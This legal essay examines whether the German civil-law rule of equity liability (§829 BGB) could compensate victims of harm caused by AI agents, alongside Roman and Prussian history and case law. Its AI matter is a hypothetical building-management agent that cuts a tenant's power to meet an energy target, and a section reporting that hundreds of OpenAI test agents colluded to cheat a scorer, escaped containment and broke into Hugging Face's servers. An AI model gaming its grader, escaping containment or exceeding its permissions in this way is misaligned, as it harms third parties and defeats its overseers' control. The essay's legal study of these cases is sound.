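# Liability without fault when an AI agent causes harm no human intended: the civil-law model of compensation on grounds of equity

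## When an AI agent causes harm and nobody is at fault

Tort law, which civil lawyers also call the law of delict, determines when a person who harms someone else must pay for it. In most countries, people ordinarily must pay if they were at fault, meaning that they acted intentionally or carelessly and the law can blame them for it. Young children and people with a severe mental disorder often cannot be at fault in this sense. Many civil codes excuse them but let a judge order them to pay for some or all of the damage when fairness between the two sides demands it, an exceptional duty known as equity liability. An AI agent, which is software that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions with little or no human approval of each step, can also cause harm and cannot be blamed for it.

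Suppose a wholesaler keeps goods worth €200,000 in a rented cold store. One weekend the power to the store goes off, and by Monday the goods are worthless. The wholesaler has no contract with whoever cut the power, and the lease puts the risk of spoiled stock on the wholesaler, so any compensation has to come from a claim in tort.

In version A of the case, a man in a psychotic episode walked into the plant room and threw the switch without understanding what he was doing.

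In version B, nobody walked in. A small property manager ran the building with an AI agent that adjusted the heating, lighting and ventilation to keep electricity use under a monthly target. The manager had bought a product made for the purpose, followed the instructions, told the agent to keep the tenants' equipment running, and watched it for several weeks without seeing anything odd before letting it work alone. Then, when it was about to miss the target, the agent cut the power to the cold store.

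The agent in version B has two human parties behind it, a developer and a deployer. The developer is the company that built the agent. The deployer is whoever uses it for their own purposes, in this case the property manager.

### What a fault claim requires

Under Section 823 of the German Civil Code, anyone who unlawfully, and either intentionally or negligently, injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar right must compensate for the resulting damage. Other codes word the rule differently, and French law is much more open about which interests it protects, but the German version is useful because it is compact and keeps the parts of the claim separate.

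The wholesaler first needs a protected interest, and ownership of the goods is one. A factory that only loses a day's production in a power cut usually gets nothing under section 823, because it has lost money but no property. Spoiled stock does count as damage to property. In 1964 the German Federal Court of Justice found such damage where a power cut had ruined the eggs in a farmer's incubator.

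Unlawfulness means, roughly, that the injurer had no justification, such as consent or self-defence. The man in version A had none. The manager's part in version B was indirect, and for indirect injuries German lawyers tend to ask at this stage whether the defendant broke a duty of care, so the question of unlawfulness overlaps with the question of fault.

Causation is simple for the man at the switch but takes more steps for the manager, who installed the agent, which then chose an action that let the store warm up. The goods would have survived without the installation, but courts also ask whether the harm was the kind one could expect to follow from the defendant's conduct. The answer depends partly on the nature of the software. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) describes systems whose decisions are neither explicitly programmed nor entirely foreseeable by their developers or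 deployers. A defendant will naturally argue that a choice nobody could foresee breaks the chain of causation.

That leaves fault, which means intent or negligence. Negligence is a failure to take the care the situation calls for. Courts judge this by what a careful person in the defendant's position would have done, so a bad result alone does not prove negligence. The man in version A is not at fault because of his incapacity, the legal state of someone whom the law cannot blame on account of age, mental disorder or unconsciousness. In version B, every human involved has capacity and may have taken enough care. The manager chose the agent sensibly, configured it carefully and tested it. Let us assume that the developer had also tested the product, had warned buyers about the limits the developer knew of, and had never seen the agent do anything like this. The wholesaler cannot sue the agent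 because it is not a legal person.

A strict judge could still find the manager in version B negligent, on the ground that a careful manager would have put the cold store's circuit breaker physically out of the agent's reach, whatever the trials showed. Version B would then be an ordinary negligence claim. It remains a hard case only if careful managers did not take that precaution at the time, or if the manager took it and the agent got around it.

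Strict liability does not require fault. A statute sets it in advance for a defined source of danger, such as a car, an animal or a defective product. The keeper of a car pays for a pedestrian's broken leg even if the driving was faultless, because the legislature has decided that whoever creates the risk should pay for the resulting harm. The traditional lists of such dangers do not include a program that manages a building, though its developer may be liable under product liability law in some cases.

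Vicarious liability makes one person liable for harm done by another who acts for them. An employer pays for the harm caused by an employee's careless driving, in many countries even if the employer did everything right. The German Civil Code, however, exempts employers who prove that they chose and supervised the employee properly. The property manager in version B used an AI agent for the manager's own business, much as an employer uses an employee. But the rules cover harm done by another person, and many legal systems also require that this person committed a tort, which software cannot do.

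### The break-in at Hugging Face

An event in the summer of 2026 shows how easily a harm that no human intended can be mistaken for a harm without fault. On 8 July, OpenAI began running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Because of an oversight in the test, some of the tasks were impossible.

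In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository and used it to look for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. On 11 July about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a separate company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks.

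OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the company's agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. The direct harm was limited. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) cites Hugging Face's finding that the intruders accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

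Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, initially asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what the agents did and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to cyber defence, rather than going to court. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). On 29 September a public interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct. A California statute signed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

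That statute removes an excuse but does not establish carelessness. If version B happened in California, a wholesaler suing the property manager for negligence would still have to identify something the manager should have done differently.

In the Hugging Face case, there were many faults to allege. On 16 November, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models, ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents were getting out. The complaint adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face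 told it, days later. OpenAI has also admitted to the Attorney General that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports.

No court has upheld these allegations, but some of the most damaging evidence comes from OpenAI. In its own report of 26 August, the company said that it had seen models leaving their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation run, and that earlier signals could have prevented the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). Letting it run would be negligent if careful people who had seen what OpenAI saw in May would have stopped the test or sealed the environment, even if nobody at OpenAI wanted an attack on Hugging Face.

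OpenAI has publicly responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This only partly answers a charge of carelessness, because common practice is evidence of what careful people do, but a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, an American appeals court held that tugboat owners could be negligent for sailing without radios even though hardly any of their competitors carried them. OpenAI would have a stronger defense if it could show that nobody yet knew how to contain such agents and that running the test was still reasonable.

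Neither suit would do much to cover the victim's own losses. The advocacy group wants an injunction. California wants court orders, the surrender of profits, the return of improperly obtained money, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Both plaintiffs want to change OpenAI's future conduct, and neither suit addresses who bears a loss that has already happened, which is the question in the cold-store case.

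### How often is there really a gap?

A liability gap arises when existing rules leave the victim of a harm without a claim against anyone. Lawyers disagree about whether AI agents create many such gaps. Herbosch thinks his colleagues exaggerate the problem. He writes that many of them treat AI as uniquely disruptive and conclude that, because nobody can fully predict or explain what the systems do, the usual tests of causation fail and the law needs new rules. He calls this attitude technological exceptionalism.

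He answers that courts have met these difficulties before. In medical malpractice cases, too, it is often uncertain whether a different treatment would have saved the patient, and courts have developed ways of dealing with that uncertainty. He would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, for which producers are already liable. On this view, AI agents are much like other products. The real difficulties arise with highly complex systems and with systems whose benefits go largely to people other than those who would have to pay for the harm. These cases call for targeted changes to existing tort law.

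Other scholars want something new but disagree on what. According to Herbosch's survey of the literature, Renee Henson would extend to AI the strict liability that American courts impose for abnormally dangerous activities, Alicia Lai would give AI systems legal personality, and Sahara Shrestha proposes a new balancing test for deciding who is liable. Herbosch opposes such proposals, and their existence does not show that current law leaves victims without compensation.

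Part of the disagreement is about what a gap would prove. Herbosch argues from law and economics, which judges a liability rule by the behaviour it encourages and the total costs it produces. A rule can do well by that measure and still leave some victims without compensation. Fault liability has always done this. If lightning strikes the cold store, the wholesaler has no one to sue, and few people call that a defect in the law. Version B feels different because somebody chose to use the agent and stood to save money by it, while the wholesaler had no say. Herbosch himself insists that victims differ in how much control they have. He contrasts the driver who chooses an autonomous car with the patient who does not know that the hospital is using AI, and the wholesaler is much closer to the patient.

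He also limits his article to systems that perform specific, targeted tasks, and treats anything with broader, human-like ability as hypothetical. That limit has become more visible in 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a narrow test, but hundreds of them organised themselves to attack it, an outside company, so they are somewhat hard to compare with an ordinary defective product.

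But the same event also makes such conduct easier to foresee. Once the press has reported that agents given a target will break rules to reach it, a deployer can hardly call that behaviour unimaginable. Precautions that looked excessive in 2025 become ordinary care, so cases in which no human is at fault should become rarer. The property manager's defence in version B also becomes weaker as more incidents are published.

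However, fault can be expensive to prove. A victim who cannot show what went wrong is no better off than one with no claim, and the developer or deployer usually holds the record of the agent's actions. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand transcripts from OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse them, yet they warned that they had relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. A wholesaler with a €200,000 loss will not pay for an inquiry on that scale. Real gaps, where nobody is at fault, may therefore be uncommon, while practical gaps, where someone is at fault but the victim cannot prove it, are frequent. Better access to evidence would help with the practical gaps.

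On the facts given, version B is a real gap in liability, because the goods are gone, the manager and the developer were careful, and no statute covers this source of danger. A claim based on fault also fails in version A, yet in many countries a judge could still order the man to pay if fairness between him and the wholesaler required it. Could the same rule apply when an AI agent cut the power, and who would have to pay?

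## Why the law excuses incapable people, and why it made an exception

To the wholesaler, version A looks like ordinary sabotage. A sane man who threw that switch would owe the full value of the goods, and a drunk man would normally owe it too. Section 827 of the German Civil Code (reprinted in its old wording in an East German edition, *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, 1956) makes people who temporarily lose their reason by drinking responsible as if they had been negligent, unless they got drunk through no fault of their own. Because the man in version A was psychotic, the wholesaler is no better off than if lightning had caused the loss.

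The rule about drink shows that judges look for a moment when the person could have understood what was at stake and chosen differently. The drinker had such a moment before the drinking got out of hand, but the psychotic man never did. Blaming him for the spoiled goods would come close to blaming him for being ill. Liability also works partly by warning people that they will have to pay for damage, which makes them take more care, but the warning has no effect on someone who cannot understand it.

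Gless and Seelmann (2016), in *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht*, trace the modern theory behind the excuse to the seventeenth century, when John Locke, Samuel von Pufendorf and their followers worked out when an act counts as a particular person's doing. Being a person in this sense required some mental hold on oneself, which writers variously described as freedom, memory or control of the will. Small children and severely impaired adults do not fully have it. When they do harm, either someone legally connected with them takes responsibility, such as a parent who failed to watch a toddler, or the victim bears the loss. Locke also observed that human laws do not punish a man when sane for what he did when mad, and concluded that they treat the sane man and the madman as different persons.

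Lawmakers cannot assess each person's mind individually, so they use categories, which can be crude. In the 1956 text, children under seven are never responsible, and those from seven to seventeen are responsible only if they had the insight to recognise their responsibility. The rule for older children also covered deaf-mute people of any age until German lawmakers removed them from it in 2002. The damage is the same whether or not the law excuses the person who caused it. When it does, the victim bears the loss, usually without having had any way of knowing about the stranger's condition.

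### A madman, an animal and a falling tile

The main Roman statute on damage to property was the lex Aquilia, which probably dates from the first half of the third century BC, according to *How the Romans Did for Us* (2003). It applied to anyone who "unlawfully" killed another person's slave or livestock, or damaged other property, and jurists gradually interpreted "unlawfully" to require fault. Cosima Möller's chapter in the collection by Gless and Seelmann gives the example of a man pruning a tree who drops a branch and kills a slave walking below. Quintus Mucius Scaevola, consul in 95 BC, held that the pruner was at fault if he had not taken a precaution that a careful person would have taken. The German Civil Code's definition of negligence goes back to this test.

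In the early third century AD the jurist Ulpian considered whether the statute covered damage by an insane person. He agreed with an earlier jurist, Pegasus, that it did not. Scott (1932), in *The Digest or Pandects*, translates the reason as a question: "how can anyone be negligent who is not in his right mind?" Ulpian compares the case to damage by an animal or a tile falling from a roof, which also gives no claim under the statute. A small child is not liable either, but an older boy is if he is capable of doing wrong.

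The comparison with the animal is imperfect. Ulpian writes elsewhere that an animal cannot do wrong because it lacks reason, which is nearly what Pegasus said about the madman. But the animal's owner still had to hand it over or pay for the damage. Klausberger (2025), in *Actio de pauperie*, recounts that this remedy already existed in the Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest code. Householders also paid double the damage when something was thrown or poured from their house onto a public way, whoever had done it. So Roman lawyers accepted liability without fault, but they attached it to people who had charge of a source of harm, and nobody owned the madman. The closest they came to holding someone else liable for a madman's acts was an action against a person who had put a sword into his hands.

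### Paying out of the injurer's own property

The natural lawyers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, who tried to derive law from reason instead of Roman authority, were less willing to leave the victim with nothing. Christian Thomasius, a jurist at Halle, argued in 1703 that natural equity obliges whoever causes damage to repair it, with or without fault. On that view a madman owes compensation like anyone else, and any exemption for him needs a justification.

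The Prussian code of 1794 took a position between those of Thomasius and Pegasus. A victim could claim against the property of a mentally ill person or a child under seven, but only for the direct damage, and only if the victim could recover nothing from the parents or supervisors. This last condition was already a rule of subsidiarity. The claim also could not touch a protected minimum, which was enough for the injurer to live on and, for a child, enough for an upbringing suited to its rank. The victim's own wealth did not matter, so in version A a rich wholesaler could have claimed on the same terms as a struggling one.

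Section 1310 of the Austrian code of 1811 introduced the comparison of means. If the victim could not recover from a careless supervisor, the judge was to ask whether the injurer, though usually not in command of his reason, had been at fault on this occasion, and whether the victim had refrained from self-defence to spare him. The judge could also consider what each side owned, and then award all or a fair part of the loss. Neither point about conduct would help the wholesaler, who was not in the building, so only the comparison of means would be left.

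### The wider rule that Germany gave up

The drafters of the German Civil Code could therefore draw on the Roman model, which imposed no liability, and the Prussian and Austrian models, which imposed some. They changed course more than once. The first commission's draft, published in 1888, included no equity liability. Critics, most famously Otto von Gierke, attacked it as too Roman and too indifferent to the weak. On 4 December 1890, according to Stolte's chronology in *Die Entstehung des BGB im Überblick*, the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, decided on a second reading, and a second commission set to work.

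The second commission, by contrast, favoured equity liability for blameless conduct in general, a version that Fischer (2025), in *Billigkeitshaftung nach § 829 BGB*, calls potentially wide. Section 829, the provision that became law, is described by Fischer as a compromise formula. It keeps equity liability but limits it to people who escape liability for fault because of their incapacity.

Suppose a careful, wealthy driver skids on invisible ice and wrecks a poor man's van. Leaving aside the special strict liability for cars, which came later, the wider rule would have let a judge order the driver to pay on grounds of fairness. Under section 829 of the German Civil Code, the judge never reaches the question of fairness, because the driver has capacity and was careful. Even an incapable person owes nothing under the section if a capable adult in the same position would not have been at fault.

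The wider rule would have weakened the main protection that a fault system gives careful people, which is safety from claims. Defendants who had proved they took care would then have had to argue about their wealth, without being able to predict the outcome. *Haftpflicht und Billigkeitskorrektiv* (Loacker, 2023) attributes general scepticism about equity rules partly to their lack of legal certainty and their openness to ideology, with National Socialism as its main example of the latter. Judges who may decide by fairness alone can interpret fairness according to their own politics or their government's. This danger is much greater when a rule applies to everybody than when it applies to a small group of defendants.

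The second commission's rule would have covered the property manager in version B, who was careful and has full capacity, but section 829 does not. A general equity rule for harm by AI agents would revive, for one technology, the idea the drafters gave up in the 1890s.

According to Kötz and Wagner's *Deliktsrecht* (2013), the lawmakers had in mind the high-spirited children of landowners on the great estates east of the Elbe, who played nasty tricks on the dependants working their parents' land. A legislature would understandably not want to leave an injured farmhand with nothing, but it is harder to say what principle requires the child to pay.

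### Why should a blameless person pay?

Lawyers have offered several justifications. All of them lead to a sensible result when the man in version A is rich, so the useful tests are a poor injurer and a rich bystander. The rich injurer has €10 million. The poor injurer lives on a disability pension and has €20,000 in savings. The rich bystander also has €10 million. She lives across the road from the cold store and had nothing to do with the power cut.

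The best-known justification is the motto *richesse oblige*, or wealth obliges, which lawyers usually credit to the Swiss jurist Johann Caspar Bluntschli. Kötz and Wagner report that some see it as the principle behind section 829, which is nicknamed the "millionaires' paragraph". The argument is that rich people have duties towards those who have less, so an injurer who is richer than the victim should pay. But throwing the switch plays no part in that reasoning, so the woman across the road would have to pay as well, as would every other millionaire in town. Such a duty may well exist, but governments normally enforce it through taxes, which fall on all rich people alike. A court that enforced it against one rich person at the request of one wholesaler would be acting arbitrarily.

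Another argument is that a loss should fall on the person it hurts less. The goods are gone, so a judgment can only move the loss from one person to another, and the same sum matters less to a richer person. Economists often model this by assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that losing half of one's wealth hurts equally at every level. If the wholesaler had €400,000, including the goods, losing them reduces the wholesaler's well-being by ln(400,000/200,000), or about 0.69. Paying for them would reduce the rich injurer's well-being by ln(10,000,000/9,800,000), or about 0.02, roughly 1/34 as much. Paying would ruin the poor injurer and still cover only a tenth of the damage.

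These figures strongly support moving the loss away from the wholesaler, but they give no reason to choose the injurer in particular. The bystander would lose the same 0.02 by paying. A thousand people paying €200 each would feel it even less, so the argument, applied consistently, leads to insurance or a public fund. The argument also doesn't explain why the payment stops at €200,000. After full compensation the wholesaler has €400,000 and the injurer €9.8 million, so another euro would still do more good in the wholesaler's hands.

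Kötz and Wagner offer a more careful version. They point out that section 829 applies only where neither side is to blame, and they think it reasonable in that situation to ask which of the two can bear the loss better. Since the threat of liability cannot influence an incapable person's behaviour, they argue, the law can aim to allocate risk efficiently instead. This gives the right result for the bystander, because the comparison covers only the injurer and the victim. But she is blameless too, and their argument includes no reason for leaving her out.

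One possible explanation lies in the reason for the excuse. Someone who does what the man in version A did normally has to pay. On this account, the law excuses him to protect a vulnerable person from ruin over something he could not help. If he has €10 million, paying would not ruin him, so the reason for the excuse is gone and the normal duty comes back. A poor injurer stays protected. The bystander owes nothing because she did nothing that would make anyone liable, so she never needed an excuse. This explanation passes all three tests. It also accounts for the protected minimum, which would be odd if hardship were irrelevant.

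The argument's weak point is its claim that the excuse exists to prevent hardship. Pegasus gave a different reason, that a madman cannot be negligent, and wealth does not make him capable of negligence. If that is the whole reason, a rich psychotic man never had a duty to be excused from, so his wealth cannot restore one.

The way courts treat capable people offers a good reply to Pegasus, though. A clumsy adult who honestly does his best can still fall short of the careful person's standard and have to pay. So tort law does not excuse everybody who could not have done better. It excuses children and the mentally ill in particular, which looks more like protection for vulnerable groups than a general rule about blame. Gaius, a Roman jurist of the second century, had seen the difficulty. He thought it fair to hold a muleteer liable when he was too weak to control his mules, because nobody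 should take on a task if they know, or ought to know, that their weakness makes it dangerous to others. The muleteer is then to blame for taking the job. This reasoning also works for drinkers, but it works less well for an adult who is simply a poor judge of distance and has never had reason to notice. The more convincing explanation of why he is liable is that the excuse exists to protect vulnerable groups, and he does not belong to one.

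The remaining argument is that the act itself ties the injurer to the harm. People feel differently about harm they have caused than about harm done by strangers, even if they could not have prevented it. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from any spectator, and we would think less of him if he did not. If that tie is real, the wholesaler has a reason to seek compensation from the man who threw the switch but not from the woman across the road. This is Thomasius's idea in a weaker form. Taken alone, it cannot explain why the injurer's means should matter, since the rich and the poor injurer both threw the switch.

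The tie is also weak in many of the cases section 829 covers. Kötz and Wagner mention a driver who loses consciousness from a brain haemorrhage and whose car runs into people on the pavement. He caused the damage much as Ulpian's falling tile did. And if Locke was right to treat the sober man and the madman as two persons, the recovered man in version A has hardly more of a tie to the spoiled goods than his neighbour has. A defender could answer that the recovered man still has the madman's body and property, and that the Romans treated ownership as enough of a tie when a mule kicked somebody.

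Wealth alone cannot be the ground of equity liability, because it doesn't distinguish the injurer from other wealthy people. Causing the harm does, and his means can then determine whether he pays and how much. But if causing harm without blame is a reason for liability, the rich and careful driver on the ice ought to pay too, and the second commission's wider rule would have allowed that. Only the argument from the excuse supports limiting liability to incapable people, because the man in the plant room, unlike the driver, did something for which any sane person would have to pay.

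Even this account does not fit the estate cases very well. Kötz and Wagner note that the parents' wealth mattered in those cases, not the child's. The landowner had played no tricks himself, and he differed from a rich bystander only in his connection to the child who had.

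## What must be shown before an incapable person has to pay

The wholesaler in version A has no claim for fault, so compensation depends on section 829 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)*. Under that section, a person whom sections 827 and 828 excuse must still pay for the damage as far as equity requires, provided that the victim cannot obtain compensation from someone with a duty of supervision and that the injurer keeps enough to live on and to support dependants. German lawyers check these conditions one by one and consider fairness only once the wholesaler has satisfied the others.

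### The act and the imagined adult

The incapable person must have done something that would have been a tort if he had been sane. Section 829 refers to the torts in sections 823 to 826, but Fischer extends it to the code's other liabilities for fault, including the one for farm animals. A farmer with dementia who lets his cattle wander onto the road could therefore owe compensation on grounds of equity. Version A easily meets this requirement, since fault was the only thing missing from the wholesaler's ordinary claim.

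The defendant's state of mind has been much more disputed. Some early commentators held that an incapable person can act intentionally or negligently in a rough sense, as when a five-year-old throws a stone at a window to break it. They called this "natural fault" and required it for equity liability. Heinsheimer, who did not yet use the phrase, argued in 1904 that judges can examine fault and capacity separately, and need to ask about capacity only after finding that the defendant acted intentionally or carelessly. Since section 829 makes up only for the missing capacity, the victim would still have to prove the rest.

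Critics replied that nobody can be at fault without the capacity for it. The Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, raised a more practical objection in a judgment of 13 December 1934 (RGZ 146, 213). It said that a judge can look for natural fault in a small child, but that doing so makes no sense with someone who was completely unconscious. Courts would have to require natural fault from children but not from the unconscious, and the lawmakers had not wanted to treat the two groups differently.

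If the requirement had simply been dropped, incapable people would have had to pay for accidents that no careful person could have avoided, and for which a sane person would owe nothing. So the Reichsgericht asked whether an average, reasonable adult, fully responsible for his actions, would have been at fault if he had done the same thing in the same situation. The Federal Court of Justice kept this test in a judgment of 21 May 1963 (BGHZ 39, 281). If the tort requires more than negligence, such as an intention to harm, the imagined adult must have had that too.

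An ordinary adult who walked into a stranger's plant room and cut the power without finding out what it supplied would be at least negligent, so version A passes. But if the switch had no label and sat beside the light switch in a corridor that all the tenants used, a careful adult could have pressed it by mistake. The psychotic man would then owe nothing either, however rich he is.

The judge imagines a sane adult in the same situation, which includes the person's surroundings but not whatever was wrong with the person. Suppose the man heard voices warning him that the cold store was about to explode. A sane adult with good evidence of an explosion would be right to cut the power. But the voices are part of the illness, so the imagined adult does not hear them and has no sign of danger. Invisible ice on a road stays in the comparison because it would catch out anybody.

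Natural fault still has a smaller role, since judges may consider it when they decide what equity requires. Kötz and Wagner give the example of a child who understood enough to deserve some reproach, but not enough to be responsible. The man in version A understood nothing, so this factor does not help the wholesaler.

### Incapacity as the only obstacle

The claim for fault must fail solely because of section 827 or 828. Section 827 covers unconsciousness and mental disturbance that rules out free will. Section 828 excuses children under seven and older minors who lack the required insight. It now also excuses children aged seven to nine who unintentionally cause damage in road or rail accidents.

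These lines can separate children who are almost the same age. HVBG's *Zur Ersatzpflicht aus Billigkeitsgründen gemäß § 829 BGB* (1994), a bulletin of the German accident insurers, describes a case involving two children on their way home from school. The victim was seven and the defendant was not quite seven, so the victim could rely only on equity. If the seven-year-old had been the defendant, the court would first have had to ask how much that child understood.

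Drunkenness shows how strictly courts apply the condition. If a man was drunk through his own fault, the wholesaler has an ordinary claim against him. A neighbouring factory that had only lost a day's production has no damaged property, so it would need section 826. That section covers intentional harm contrary to public policy, and the code treats the drinker as merely negligent. Fischer would not let the factory fall back on section 829, because the drinker counts as responsible. If somebody had secretly drugged the man's drink, he would not be responsible, and the wholesaler could again rely on equity.

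Judges also ask whether the person was careless before becoming incapable. Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered this in a 1994 judgment (*BGH NJW 1995, 452*, also reported as BGHZ 127, 186). In July 1989 a 21-year-old driver lost control while turning right, crossed to the other side of the road and hit an 18-year-old cyclist. He drove on for 50 metres, dragging her bicycle, and when he stopped he did not know where he was. Doctors found a large cyst pressing on his brain, and a medical expert concluded that he had suffered his first epileptic seizure at the wheel.

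The driver had noticed headaches and trouble concentrating before the accident, but the appeal court did not blame him for driving because a specialist had examined him and found nothing wrong with his brain. If the man in version A had stopped taking his medicine against medical advice, knowing what had happened the last time, a court could well find that he was negligent when he stopped. The wholesaler would then have an ordinary claim for fault.

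### The supervisor comes first

Under section 832, anyone with a legal duty to supervise a minor, or an adult who needs supervision because of a mental or physical condition, is liable for the damage that person unlawfully causes. So is a clinic or anyone else who takes on the supervision by contract. Supervisors are presumed to have failed in their duty, but they can avoid liability by proving that they did what was required or that the damage would have happened anyway. Fischer suggests that a parent could prove the second by pointing to other children who had done the same thing under constant supervision.

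Parents' duty to supervise is not very demanding. In 2009, the Federal Court of Justice accepted that ordinary five-year-olds may play outside if their parents check on them every 15 to 30 minutes. Parents who do this are not liable, and the victim can then claim against the child under section 829. Such a claim is therefore possible only if the parents were careful or cannot pay.

In version A, perhaps nobody had a duty to supervise the man, since most adults with a mental illness live on their own responsibility. The case would be different if he had walked out of a psychiatric clinic because a nurse left a locked ward open. If the clinic could pay, the wholesaler would have to claim from the clinic, and the man would owe nothing. If the clinic were bankrupt, the wholesaler could turn to the man, because section 829 rules out his liability only to the extent that the victim can actually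 obtain compensation from the clinic. Both would then be liable to the wholesaler. Section 840 would let the man recover whatever he paid from the clinic, but a claim against a bankrupt clinic would not be worth much.

The wholesaler has to prove that there is no supervisor it can recover from. The code's time limits make up for this a little, because the three-year limitation period does not start until the victim knows that the injurer was incapable and that no supervisor has to pay.

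### When equity demands payment

The cyclist's case is the leading authority on fairness. She spent two months in hospital and had lasting damage to her hearing and knees. The strict liability of car keepers covered her medical costs and lost income, but it did not then cover pain and suffering, so she needed section 829 for that part of her claim.

The appeal court rejected her claim. It reasoned that the driver, who earned 3,800 marks a month before tax, was not much richer than she was, that her training had taken only half a year longer, and that he was ill too, with cysts that might come back. The Bundesgerichtshof found that the appeal judges should have counted the driver's compulsory insurance as part of his means. It also found that they should not have weighed his illness equally against her injuries, because the accident had caused her injuries and had nothing to do with his cysts.

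The court sent the case back without deciding whether the victim would get anything. It held that liability without fault is an exception in German tort law, so payment is due only if the circumstances as a whole "really require" it, not whenever equity would permit it. The test is stricter for pain and suffering when the victim has already recovered all her financial losses. Her injuries must then be serious, especially lasting ones, and refusing compensation must be plainly unfair.

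The difference matters most in close cases. If the man in version A has €600,000 and the wholesaler has €400,000, a judge could reasonably find it fair either to order payment or to leave the loss with the wholesaler. The claim then fails, because nothing requires payment. If the man has €10 million and the loss would close the wholesaler's small business, the claim is much stronger. Even then, spoiled stock counts for less than bodily injury, because judges also consider how serious the harm is. A judge may also award only part of the loss.

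The case is harder if two psychotic patients were in the plant room and nobody can tell which of them threw the switch. Section 830 makes everyone involved responsible when the victim cannot establish whose act caused the damage, and Fischer reports that lawyers agree it can be combined with section 829. They disagree about what happens if one patient is rich and the other poor. On the prevailing view, the wholesaler gets nothing from either, because section 830 helps only victims who certainly have a claim against somebody, and there would be no claim if the poor patient had thrown the switch. Larenz and Canaris, in a standard textbook, would hold the rich patient liable but deduct the poor one's share.

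### How far the courts have stretched the rule

German judges may apply a statute by analogy to a case it does not cover if lawmakers left the gap by oversight and the interests at stake are comparable. They have applied section 829 this way in several situations, although they call the provision an exception.

In a judgment of 15 January 1957 (BGHZ 23, 90), the Federal Court of Justice considered people who had not acted in the legal sense. A driver had a brain haemorrhage, and the car ran onto the pavement and injured pedestrians. An act in tort law is behaviour that the will can control, and the driver had no such control. Section 829 requires every element of a tort except capacity, including an act, so on a literal reading the pedestrians have no claim.

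The court applied the section anyway, because the driver lacked responsibility much as someone with a mental disturbance does. According to Kötz and Wagner, it does not matter whether the attack removed the driver's capacity, ruled out fault, or ended all control by the will. A different answer would have been hard to defend, because section 827 expressly mentions unconsciousness, and people who are completely unconscious rarely do anything that counts as an act. It would also have let the more severely impaired person escape liability while the less impaired one paid. So the wholesaler could still rely on section 829 if the man in the plant room had had a seizure and fallen against the switch.

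The imagined adult has to be conscious. An unconscious adult would not be at fault either, so if the judge left the haemorrhage in the comparison, no such claim could succeed. The judge therefore compares the defendant with a driver who was awake and steered onto the pavement.

The judgment of 1963 dealt with minors who do have capacity. Fischer defines the insight needed for capacity as the ability to see that an act is wrong and that one will have to answer for it. A ten-year-old usually has it. But German courts measure a child's care against that of other children of the same age, and a ten-year-old who plays with a switch may be no more careless than most. In that case the child was not negligent, so there is no claim under section 823. The wording of section 829 gives no claim either, because the child had capacity, though, oddly, a six-year-old who did the same thing might have to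 pay.

The judges reasoned that both children lack the maturity that tort liability requires, but that a child who cannot recognise responsibility usually lacks more of it than one who cannot act with an adult's care. If equity can make the less mature child pay, it must also be able to make the more mature one pay. The commentator Oechsler criticises the underlying distinction, which treats a young person's general understanding as a matter of capacity and their grasp of the particular danger as a matter of fault. Most writers still accept the result. Some also want to measure the elderly against others of their age, which would likewise free some of them from fault liability.

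This judgment extended equity liability to people who had capacity and had met the standard the law set for them. The 1963 reasoning does not apply to the property manager in version B, although he also had capacity and was careful. The ten-year-old escaped fault only because the law expects less of children, and an adult who played with the switch would have been negligent. The manager met the full standard for adults, so he did not need a lower one to escape fault.

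The courts also apply the section in reverse, to decide whether an incapable victim should receive less. Under section 254 of the code, victims who carelessly contributed to their own injury receive less. A child without capacity cannot be careless, so under that rule alone a negligent cyclist who hits a five-year-old would have to pay in full even if the child ran into the road. According to Kötz and Wagner, German courts first look for contributory fault, and if they find none because of the child's age, they ask whether equity still requires a reduction. Fischer argues that it would be inconsistent to make incapable people pay for harm they do to others but to ignore their conduct when they are hurt themselves. In practice, judges have refused to reduce children's claims against drivers with compulsory insurance.

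Austrian law has the same extension. Under a headnote of the Austrian Supreme Court (OGH, 1968), section 1310 of the Austrian code applies beyond its wording to minors who are the victims, and judges must take account of their age and mental development. The headnote cites an April 1944 decision of the Reichsgericht, which was then also the highest civil court for Austria.

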